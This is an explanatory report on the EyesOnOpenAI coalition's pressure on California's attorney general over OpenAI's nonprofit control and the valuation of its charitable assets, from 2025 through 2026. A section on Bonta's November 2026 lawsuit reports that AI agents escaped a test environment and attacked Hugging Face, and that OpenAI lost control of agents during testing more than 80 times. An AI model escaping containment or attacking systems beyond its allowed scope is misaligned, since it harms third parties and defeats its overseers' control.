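# The EyesOnOpenAI coalition's response to OpenAI's May 2025 decision to keep nonprofit control

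## OpenAI's nonprofit, the coalition, and the plan announced in May 2025

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit charity, and a nonprofit has controlled the business ever since. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. On 5 May 2025 it withdrew the proposal and said that the nonprofit would stay in control of a restructured company. In the months between, a coalition of California foundations, nonprofits and labor groups, later named EyesOnOpenAI, had urged the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to step in. After the May announcement, its members still wanted to know what the nonprofit's assets were worth and whether a nonprofit so close to the company could really control it.

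### A charity with a company beneath it

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others set up OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit corporation in December 2015. It has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025 (OpenAI, *Our structure*). Its certificate of incorporation, which the coalition later quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), gave its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public benefit. The certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to its stated purposes and barred any director, officer or private person from profiting from its income or assets. OpenAI (2024) reported that it raised $137 million in cash donations as a nonprofit, plus computing credits.

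By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. In March of that year they created a company under the nonprofit and moved most of the staff into it. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit agreed in advance and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

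The nonprofit's board controlled the company. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

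The board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. A majority of employees threatened to quit. Altman soon returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

A year later OpenAI proposed a different structure. In a blog post of 27 December 2024, it wrote that investors were willing to back it but, at the scale of capital it now required, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The capped-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC and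 hire its own staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI did not explicitly say that the nonprofit would lose control, an omission that reporters noticed at the time. But the Delaware Department of Justice's later *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the first proposal as one that would remove the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business. Funding terms made the proposal somewhat urgent. The $6.6 billion that investors provided in October 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years, and the Japanese group SoftBank had promised tens of billions more on a similar condition.

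### Why an attorney general has a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors part with its property for too little or spend it on the wrong purpose, and American law gives much of the job of holding them to account to the state attorney general. Charitable assets are property that a nonprofit may use only for the particular charitable purpose it declared, not for good works in general. The coalition's petition cites a 1977 California case about a corporation that had run a hospital for many years and wanted to put its assets into medical clinics. The court ruled that it could not, regardless of whether clinics were a desirable use.

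California's attorney general can investigate whether a charity is following its founding documents, question people under oath, demand records and go to court. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both have authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, because it has its headquarters in California and is incorporated in Delaware. The petitioners argued that Delaware law governs the nonprofit's internal affairs, such as bylaws and board meetings, but that California has the closer tie to its assets because the nonprofit built them up there. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI needed both attorneys general to approve its restructuring.

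Bonta's office questioned OpenAI before the company had published its plan. On 6 December 2024, after press reports of a coming conversion, deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin wrote to the company. According to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, Lamerdin cited the clauses that dedicate OpenAI's assets to its charitable purpose. He asked OpenAI to provide, by 8 January, its restructuring plan, an explanation of how it meant to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and the value of those assets. Bonta's office said the investigation was ongoing and would not say whether OpenAI had replied.

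### The coalition and its petition

Public Citizen, a national consumer organization, complained before the California groups did, writing repeatedly to the attorneys general of both states after the events of November 2023. The coalition formed later, when OpenAI began exploring structures that would weaken or end nonprofit control, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Its leaders were the San Francisco Foundation, a large community foundation headed by Fred Blackwell, and LatinoProsperity, an advocacy group headed by Orson Aguilar that works on the Latino wealth gap. Its members included The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, which were themselves created through the conversion of nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s.

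Their first joint step was a letter to Bonta on 29 January 2025. Twenty-seven leaders of foundations and nonprofits signed it. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025), they asked him to investigate OpenAI's past and planned operations, and to block any conversion unless OpenAI's charitable assets were properly valued and reserved for public benefit.

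The 29-page petition followed on 9 April. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described it as a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond. About 60 organizations signed, not counting a few repeated entries. They included 23 of the 27 January signatories, and labor groups now joined: the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council, the UFCW Western States Council and United Domestic Workers. The name EyesOnOpenAI appears in neither document. The coalition was using it publicly by August 2025 and still used it in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a press release about a further letter to Bonta.

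The petitioners' central allegation was that OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets and had let private interests divert them for profit. In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff, research and computing resources out of the charity and into a company. The petitioners conceded that this was "technically acceptable", but only because the nonprofit's board controlled the company. On their account, the lawfulness of everything since 2019 depends on that control. They argued that it had proved ineffective in November 2023, when the board tried to remove the chief executive and lost several of its own members instead, and that the December plan would abolish even formal control.

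The petitioners also complained that in 2020 the nonprofit had rewritten its statement of purpose and dropped a commitment to seek to "open source" its technology, meaning to release it for anyone to use. They inferred a profit motive because the change came soon after OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft began, though they admitted that there are real arguments against open-source AI. They also argued that OpenAI was breaking the conditions of its federal tax exemption, because a charity may not operate for the benefit of private parties. They relied on reports that Microsoft was entitled to 75 percent of profits until it recovered its $13 billion investment and 49 percent after that, up to a cap of apparently $92 billion, with 2 percent for the nonprofit in the meantime. They acknowledged that the terms were not entirely public.

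That caveat applies to much of the document. The petitioners had no access to OpenAI's books or contracts, and they argued from its blog posts, its tax filings and the press. So their first request was for a "robust investigation", with discovery and forensic accounting. Their second was for a lawsuit, and they specified what it should achieve:

- The court would halt the restructuring until Bonta's office had fully addressed the concerns about assets, control and purpose.
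- OpenAI would account for all the assets it had received, spent, invested and developed. Any estimate of their full market value would include the nonprofit's existing right to direct OpenAI, and the total could not fall below $97.4 billion, the sum that Musk and a group of investors had bid for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025.
- All the charitable assets would go to new or existing charities "fully independent of OpenAI", with strong independent boards and a record that showed they could do the work.

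The coalition's press release, the Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025), shortened this to a halt until Bonta had calculated the market value of the assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits. The coalition did not ask in either version for OpenAI's existing nonprofit board to stay in charge, and it did not object to a for-profit OpenAI as such. "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit," Blackwell said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. He wanted the assets accounted for and the process to end with an independent entity.

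An OpenAI spokesman told KQED that the board meant to strengthen the nonprofit and was not selling it. In its formal answer to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had dropped the plan they had petitioned against.

### The plan of 5 May 2025

Altman and Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, announced the replacement plan in a post by OpenAI (2025). The nonprofit would continue to control the business, and the capped-profit company would still become a PBC, with the same mission as the nonprofit. The profit caps would be removed, and investors, employees and the nonprofit would all hold ordinary stock. The nonprofit would be a "big shareholder", with a stake "in an amount supported by independent financial advisors".

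Taylor would not tell reporters how big the nonprofit's stake in the PBC would be. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Reverses Course, Says Its Nonprofit Will Continue to Control Business* (2025) reports him saying that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, and that at first they would likely be the same people as on the nonprofit's board. He called the restructuring a "recapitalization", OpenAI's word for replacing capped-profit interests with ordinary shares.

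| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC | The nonprofit, which chooses the PBC's directors |
| What investors hold | A share of profits up to a cap | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares |
| What the nonprofit holds | All returns above the caps | Shares at a "fair valuation" | A large shareholding of unstated size |

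Control is the only row of the table in which the May plan clearly differs from the December plan. Under both plans, the nonprofit gives up its claim to all profits above the caps and receives shares instead. Whether it gains from this exchange depends on how many shares it gets, and OpenAI had not said how many that would be.

OpenAI gave separate reasons for keeping the nonprofit in control and for restructuring anyway. Taylor and Altman both wrote that they had decided to keep nonprofit control after hearing from "civic leaders", whom they did not name, and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general. The coalition may well have been among those leaders, but former OpenAI employees had also petitioned the two states, and Musk was suing to block the conversion, so it is hard to say how much the coalition contributed to the reversal.

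Altman wrote that profit caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He did not explain why, but presumably a cap matters most when a single winner could collect an enormous surplus, and less when rivals compete it away. His other reason for the restructuring was that OpenAI would need hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually need trillions, to make its services available to everyone. He told reporters that a PBC was "a more understandable structure" and would make acquisitions easier. He conceded that a "fully normal company" might find it even easier to raise funds, but thought this plan was comfortably good enough for that.

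Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings told Wired that she would review the new plan to make sure that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control over the for-profit entity", as quoted in Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta told the Associated Press that it was reviewing the plan and that this "remains an ongoing matter". The same day, the coalition renewed its call for Bonta to investigate.

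## What the coalition said and how it kept pressing Bonta

### The response on 5 May 2025

Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation answered OpenAI on the day of the announcement. In a statement that the foundation's *News Round-Up* reproduces from the Los Angeles Times, he said he was glad that OpenAI was responding to questions about its restructuring. But he said the plan did not address what he called the fundamental problem, "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit". The Associated Press also quoted him as saying that if OpenAI was serious about benefiting humanity, it should hand its charitable assets to "an independent public trust completely separate from any for-profit interests".

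The coalition also repeated its request for an investigation, and Bonta's office said that it was still talking to OpenAI.

The coalition had never opposed conversion as such. It wanted the charitable assets valued and placed in independent hands, and the May plan did neither. That likely explains Blackwell's reaction, even though OpenAI had just given up the most criticized part of its proposal.

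The new plan was arguably further from the coalition's wishes than the December proposal in one respect, because keeping the nonprofit in control also kept it tied to the company. The December proposal would have made the nonprofit a separate grantmaking charity. With a fair price and a new board, it would have closely resembled the independent charity the petitioners wanted.

### Another group of critics, with a different aim

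The experts and former OpenAI employees behind an open letter called Not For Private Gain had more reason than the coalition to be pleased with the decision. More than 30 people signed the letter in April 2025, including nine former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, wrote at the time that the coalition concentrated on whether the nonprofit would receive fair market value for what it gave up, while the signatories concentrated on who would control the development of AGI. The signatories asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt the restructuring, demand transparency and make sure the nonprofit kept control. They argued that giving up control would itself endanger the charitable purpose, which implies that no price would have been high enough.

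The May plan granted these critics' main request, at least in name. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy and ethics adviser who led their effort, told the Associated Press that he was pleased OpenAI was listening but still worried about the details. A week later the group wrote to both attorneys general again. Semafor's *OpenAI's for-profit plan switch isn't enough, opponents say* (2025) quotes the letter as saying the plan might be "a step in the right direction". The group doubted that a large shareholding would give the nonprofit total control, and asked whether the company would still have a legal duty to put its mission first. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the nonprofit would continue to control the PBC, "full stop".

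OpenAI's lawyers answered the coalition's petition the same week with a 13-page letter to Bonta, which was not public until the newsletter Obsolete obtained it. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes the letter as a legal defense of the new plan, which the two attorneys general could still block, and as a sign that OpenAI feared anything that might slow its fundraising. The lawyers did write that OpenAI valued the "critical work of civic leaders and organizations".

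OpenAI had already set up a commission to advise it on future giving, and it later promised $50 million to nonprofits and other mission-focused organizations. These friendlier approaches to the nonprofit world concerned how OpenAI would spend charitable money, but the petitioners had asked how much of it there was and who should hold it.

### Letters, commentary and a shared campaign in 2025

The coalition met Bonta in May, and in June it sent him what Nonprofit Quarterly calls an urgent letter, again urging him to investigate the nonprofit's structure. According to the publication, the coalition wanted him to get a valuation of the nonprofit's assets "unrelated to its commercial operations" and have them moved to a separate nonprofit. It also wanted the new organization's board to be chosen through a transparent process and to have the power to monitor OpenAI's business.

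In July, Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity and Catherine Bracy, who runs the advocacy group TechEquity, made the argument publicly in a CalMatters commentary, *Why California's attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI*. It began by noting that, days after promising to keep nonprofit control, OpenAI had agreed to pay nearly $6.5 billion for io, a start-up created by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, and that it was also planning a huge data center in the United Arab Emirates. Aguilar and Bracy argued that such deals require OpenAI to sell stakes in the company and so erode the nonprofit's control. Issuing new shares does shrink everyone else's portion of the profits, but it doesn't necessarily erode control, because a nonprofit with a separate right to choose the directors can keep that right however many shares the company issues. OpenAI had not yet published the terms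 that would show whether its nonprofit would have such a right.

Their questions did not depend on the deals:

- Which of OpenAI's entities owns the technology?
- How will OpenAI prevent conflicts of interest and self-dealing among its executives and investors?
- Who will receive the money that the for-profit company makes?
- What happens when shareholders' interests conflict with the public interest that the nonprofit must serve?

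Aguilar and Bracy then made three demands of the attorneys general. They wanted a robust investigation of OpenAI's governance, including whether it had complied with California charity law. They also wanted all nonprofit assets "unrelated to governance" fairly valued and transferred to a new, fully independent charity. Finally, they wanted a truly independent nonprofit board with continuing power to hold OpenAI accountable.

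The words "unrelated to governance" mark a change from the April petition, which had asked for all the charitable assets to go to independent charities. Aguilar and Bracy now proposed that the nonprofit give up its wealth but said it could keep its power over the company, provided that the people exercising that power were independent. This was a sensible response to the May plan because it no longer forced a choice between an independent charity and nonprofit control, though it also gave the coalition two demands to win instead of one. Nonprofit Quarterly's version differs slightly, in that the new charity's board would oversee the business.

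In August the coalition, now calling itself EyesOnOpenAI, joined forces with the lead authors of Not For Private Gain and with The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. On the 4th they published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them Hinton, the economist Oliver Hart and nine former members of OpenAI's staff. They addressed it to OpenAI, not to Bonta. Encode (2025), an advocacy group whose general counsel was one of the lead authors of Not For Private Gain, lists the subjects of its seven questions:

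1. OpenAI's legal duty to put its charitable mission first
2. whether the nonprofit would lose power
3. the financial conflicts of the nonprofit's directors
4. the caps on investors' profits
5. the commercialization of AGI
6. OpenAI's commitment to its charter, a statement of principles about how it would develop AGI
7. the nonprofit's operating agreement with the company beneath it

Most of these questions were closer to the former employees' concerns than to the coalition's. The fourth involves money, because the nonprofit was entitled to everything above the caps, but none of the seven includes a request to value the nonprofit's assets or transfer them to anyone else. Aguilar's comment on the letter was about secrecy. He said OpenAI held "billions in charitable assets" and was "operating behind closed doors".

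### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

By October 2025, OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk and suggested that the nonprofits had some connection to him. The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and saw them as intimidation.

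The Verge article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* names the San Francisco Foundation, one of the coalition's two leaders, among the subpoena recipients. It does not name LatinoProsperity, the other leader. It also names the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Encode, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the campaign group Ekō. The Midas Project, the coalition's partner in the August letter, received a subpoena too.

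The coalition kept up its campaign despite OpenAI's subpoenas, which Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, defended as a way to preserve evidence and find out whether competitors were backing the critics. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he points out that Encode had sided with Musk early in the litigation, which is a reasonable explanation for subpoenaing Encode. It does not obviously explain subpoenaing the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation whose complaint was about charitable assets. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, told NBC News that the foundation had criticized OpenAI because philanthropy is its field. A search for Musk's money also would not seem to require everything OpenAI requested. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said OpenAI had demanded his group's communications with journalists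 and lawmakers.

### Bonta's decision of October 2025

OpenAI gave Bonta formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October, Bonta conditionally agreed not to oppose the new structure, which fell short of endorsing it. OpenAI completed the transaction the next day.

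Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's first plan and the revised one. He said he had won concessions ensuring that charitable assets would go to "their intended purpose" and that OpenAI would prioritize safety and stay in California. He also promised to keep "a close eye" on whether OpenAI adhered to its mission.

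According to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* on the restructuring, the coalition commended Bonta for listening to its concerns and for committing to enforce directors' duties and deal with conflicts of interest. It still objected to the nonprofit's lack of independence and to how OpenAI's assets had been valued. Bell said the coalition had consistently asked for a "fair and independent valuation" and independent governance of the assets. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked for details of any safeguards for the nonprofit's independence.

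The coalition had gained rather little of what it requested. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a large stake in the company, but no outside charity received anything, and most of the Foundation's directors still sat on the company's board. The Not For Private Gain group had gained more of what it wanted. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions to the two attorneys general and called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 proposal, chiefly because the nonprofit would keep authority over safety and security decisions. The statement also described one "poignant loss", the nonprofit's earlier right to govern AGI once OpenAI had built it.

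The group sounded gloomier in September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026) described the restructuring as "a major loss for the public". The two verdicts can be reconciled, because the first mainly compared the outcome with OpenAI's original proposal, which was worse, while the second seems to compare it with the structure it replaced. In both, the group treated the nonprofit's authority over safety as the most valuable thing preserved.

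In a May 2026 press release published by the Economic Security Project, the coalition called itself "one of the driving forces" that pushed Bonta to investigate and led OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. But Bonta says the investigation began in the spring of 2024, and his office was already questioning OpenAI in December 2024, before the coalition sent its first letter in January 2025. The coalition may have influenced what he asked for after the inquiry had started.

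### Asking Bonta to revisit the deal

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026 and brought out private messages and testimony from OpenAI's leaders. This gave the coalition better material than the public documents it had relied on in 2025. On 6 May it announced a new letter asking Bonta to revisit his agreement in light of that evidence.

The letter said that the trial record raised questions about private enrichment, whether OpenAI had fully accounted for the nonprofit's assets, and how far Microsoft had influenced the choice of directors. Aguilar made the most direct argument for reopening the deal, saying that evidence increasingly suggested OpenAI had "withheld important facts" when it sought Bonta's approval. If so, Bonta would have consented without knowing important facts about the deal. The letter was more cautious, saying that assets "may not have been fully accounted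 for" and that safeguards might be insufficient.

The coalition asked Bonta to conduct an independent, third-party valuation of the nonprofit's assets and make sure the nonprofit received what it was owed before OpenAI sold shares to the public. It also asked him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the memorandum provided independent oversight and protected against conflicts of interest.

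These requests were more modest than those of 2025. The coalition still described its goal as independent charitable control of the assets, but it no longer explicitly asked Bonta to move them to a new charity. It asked him to check that the existing Foundation had received enough and was independent enough. That was probably a more realistic request once the recapitalization was complete.

Later in May the coalition wrote again, this time about a contract between OpenAI and Cerebras Systems, a chip company in which several of OpenAI's leaders had invested. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition asked Bonta to investigate the contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, to compel OpenAI to produce documents about the alleged conflicts, and to confirm that the current structure was strong enough to oversee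 its executives. The week before, a jury had rejected Musk's lawsuit because he had waited too long to file it. The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI's share sale but did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so it left the coalition's case largely unchanged.

By July the coalition was also lobbying the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share offerings. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, describe a letter urging the SEC to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks to investors. They argued that the SEC should pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI did so. They were now also appealing to new shareholders, who would bear the cost if a regulator or court later required OpenAI to transfer more shares to the nonprofit.

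In the same article, Aguilar and Bracy report that Bonta's office, answering a public records request, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI. This is the most direct reply from his office that coalition members have reported. Aguilar and Bracy do not say what the investigation was about. They published on 22 July 2026, one day after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked another company, so the confirmation almost certainly concerned something other than the hack. The subject could equally have been compliance with the memorandum or an unrelated matter.

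The coalition marked the first anniversary of the deal with a website, the *OpenAI Report Card*. The *Report Card* refers to the May 2026 letter to Bonta as its writers' own, which suggests the coalition wrote the site. It mentions an event of 14 October 2026 and describes Bonta as investigating the hack, not yet suing over it, so it probably dates from late October or early November.

They graded OpenAI, subject by subject, on how well it had met its duties under the law and the memorandum. On nonprofit control, they found that it had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". The Foundation had added a director who did not also sit on the company's board, as the memorandum required, but only about six weeks before the deadline. They were harsher on safety, accusing OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement and dismantling its safety teams. In 2025, Not For Private Gain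 had focused on safety more than EyesOnOpenAI had. By the autumn of 2026, both groups were asking whether the Foundation could really supervise the company's handling of dangerous models.

### Bonta's lawsuit of November 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Bonta responded by announcing an investigation in September, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. That day he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

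Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. According to the summary of the case in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI has said that the July incident did not affect customer data and that it is isolating its tests better and adding monitoring.

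In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, misleading the public about its safeguards, and obstructing his investigation. The title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Neither is a charity law. A prosecutor could in principle use the Unfair Competition Law to pursue a breach of charity law, since it covers unlawful practices in general, but Bonta's complaint does not do this.

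Some of Bonta's complaints overlap with the coalition's. He attributes the attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", which is close to what the coalition had been telling him about OpenAI's priorities. He also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. The coalition, too, had long complained of secrecy.

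But if Bonta wins, the coalition still won't get what it has asked for since January 2025. He wants court orders to end the alleged practices, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, repayment of money wrongly obtained, and the surrender of any resulting profits. None of these would value the nonprofit's assets, move them to an independent charity, or change who sits on the Foundation's board. And because the Foundation is a defendant, any penalty against it would presumably come out of charitable funds.

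## The dispute over what the charitable assets are worth

The coalition based its claim on what OpenAI owned before it had investors. According to the petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, the nonprofit received almost $50 million in donations and grants in 2018 alone. It paid no tax on its assets, and it recruited a team of leading AI scientists, who built GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The petitioners argued that the law dedicated all of this to charity, and that whatever grew out of it still belongs to the public. They had asked Bonta to secure the independent valuation and transfer on that basis.

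### What the coalition's figures measure

The petition gives OpenAI's value as $157 billion in one place, which was investors' valuation in October 2024, and as $300 billion in another, the figure reported in early 2025. Both figures cover the whole company, including the parts that belonged to Microsoft, other investors and employees. But the coalition's press release, published by the Economic Security Project, described "up to $300 billion" as charitable assets and quoted Fred Blackwell referring to "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets".

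The nonprofit can't have owned the full $300 billion, even on the petitioners' own account. That would have left the investors with nothing, yet the petitioners complained at length about how much of the profit Microsoft would get. They were more careful in their formal request, which used a minimum of $97.4 billion, taken from Musk's bid.

To work out one owner's share of a company's value, you need to know who gets paid first and how much, which was unusually hard to determine for the capped-profit company. The petitioners put the nonprofit's share of profits at 2 percent, and 2 percent of $300 billion is only $6 billion. But this leaves out the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps, which might have been worth far more or nothing. The petitioners also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the nonprofit's ownership stake. They had exaggerated the sum at risk, but the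 lack of information was a good reason to ask for an official valuation.

### The health-care conversions of the 1990s

The coalition modeled its remedy on the precedent of California's health insurers. Blue Cross of California started as a nonprofit and moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. Blue Cross then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, The California Endowment and the California Health Care Foundation, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. The charitable assets of HealthNet, another health-care nonprofit, went to create The California Wellness Foundation.

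Like OpenAI, Blue Cross had put its business into a subsidiary and paid in shares. These similarities help the coalition less than one might expect, because they suggest there is nothing obviously improper about compensating a charity with stock. The coalition valued those deals because of who received the stock. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the earlier agreements had deliberately kept the new foundations separate from the companies that had produced their wealth.

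### OpenAI's answer

In a letter to Bonta dated 15 May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers rejected the demand for a valuation. They argued mainly that the nonprofit was not converting to a for-profit or selling anything. They wrote that the petitioners wanted a valuation "premised on a change of control that will not occur".

That answers one part of the demand. The petitioners had wanted the price to include the nonprofit's right to direct OpenAI, but the nonprofit doesn't need to be paid for a right it keeps. The same letter, however, says that the nonprofit "will exchange its current economic interests" in the capped-profit company for shares in the PBC. The nonprofit could get too little in that exchange even if it keeps control. OpenAI seems to have accepted this in practice. The nonprofit also kept control in 2019, and its board still obtained an independent valuation of what it was handing over.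 In May 2025 OpenAI promised the nonprofit a stake that independent advisers would support.

The lawyers relied on the 2019 valuation to argue that the nonprofit had not been cheated earlier. They wrote that the nonprofit received a capped stake in the new company equal to the fair market value of the assets it gave up, along with the right to everything above the caps. They did not name the valuer or give the figure, which makes the claim hard to check. The petitioners had also alleged that OpenAI should have reported the transfer to the attorney general. The lawyers replied that it had, citing a November 2020 filing, made about 20 months after OpenAI announced the new company.

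They also argued that the charitable assets now consist "principally" of the nonprofit's equity, and that nobody had diverted it. This is a good answer to the $300 billion figure, because a parent organization owns its interest in a subsidiary and not the subsidiary's technology or staff. It is a much weaker answer to the request for a valuation, because if equity is nearly all the charity has, the terms on which it gives up that equity matter a great deal.

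OpenAI's lawyers were right about the statute on health-care conversions. The section of California's Corporations Code that they cite covers nonprofits that operate or control a health facility, and OpenAI does neither. But the petitioners had mostly cited the conversions as examples of a good outcome. They based their legal case on general charity law, which they argued lets Bonta ensure that the nonprofit gets full market value "in any restructuring". The conversions resemble the December 2024 plan more than the May 2025 plan, because in December OpenAI was still proposing that the charity give up control of the business.

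The lawyers dismissed Musk's offer as a "sham bid by a financially motivated competitor" and said it was irrelevant because control was not for sale. Both objections are reasons to distrust the bid as a measure of what the assets are worth. A rival who wants to disrupt a company's fundraising may name a price he doesn't expect to pay, and a buyer normally pays extra for control.

The nonprofit eventually received shares that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, a third more than the $97.4 billion Musk had offered. Those shares were 26 percent of the company, while Musk's offer was about 32 percent of the $300 billion at which investors were reportedly valuing OpenAI at the time. The lower percentage doesn't show that the nonprofit was underpaid, because Musk's price would have bought control as well.

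### Why the swap needed a price

This illustration uses invented totals to compare a residual claim with a simple 26 percent of the shares. Under the residual claim, the nonprofit gets everything left after investors and employees are paid their capped claims, which add up to $1 trillion.

| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's residual above the caps | 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
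| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The shares and the old claim are worth the same when the company's value V, in trillions of dollars, satisfies V − 1 = 0.26V, which gives V ≈ 1.35. The nonprofit is better off with the shares below that value and with the old claim above it. At $5 trillion, the old claim is worth about three times as much as the shares.

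The old claim has value even while the company is worth $0.5 trillion, because the company might grow. Suppose it will end up worth either $0.5 trillion or $5 trillion, and the probability of the larger outcome is p. On average, the old claim is then worth $4p trillion and the shares are worth $(0.13(1 − p) + 1.3p) trillion, so the old claim is worth more once p exceeds about 4.6 percent. A fairly small chance of enormous success therefore makes the swap a bad one on average, and whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends heavily on how likely such success was.

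In 2019, OpenAI wrote, in a passage the petitioners quote, that success would generate "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and employees. If so, most of the value would have gone to the nonprofit. But the petitioners also wrote that the caps were so high that they might be "entirely theoretical". If that is true, the nonprofit gave up little when it agreed to remove them.

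A charity could also reasonably prefer the shares even if they were worth somewhat less on average, because they have value now. OpenAI's lawyers said the exchange would give the nonprofit "more immediate access to capital".

The illustration leaves out the capped stake that the nonprofit held in addition to the residual, so it makes the old arrangement look slightly worse than it was. It also leaves out the effect of raising new money. Under the old structure, new investors would have added capped claims and pushed the break-even point up, while under the new structure, selling new shares shrinks the 26 percent. The caps may also total well above or below $1 trillion.

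In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit's previous financial stake had in effect been "much, much larger" than 26 percent and that the exchange transferred hundreds of billions of dollars away from it. A loss that large is plausible if OpenAI had a real chance of becoming worth several trillion dollars, but much less so if the caps would rarely have mattered.

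### What the nonprofit received in October 2025

When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit held about 26 percent of the PBC, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

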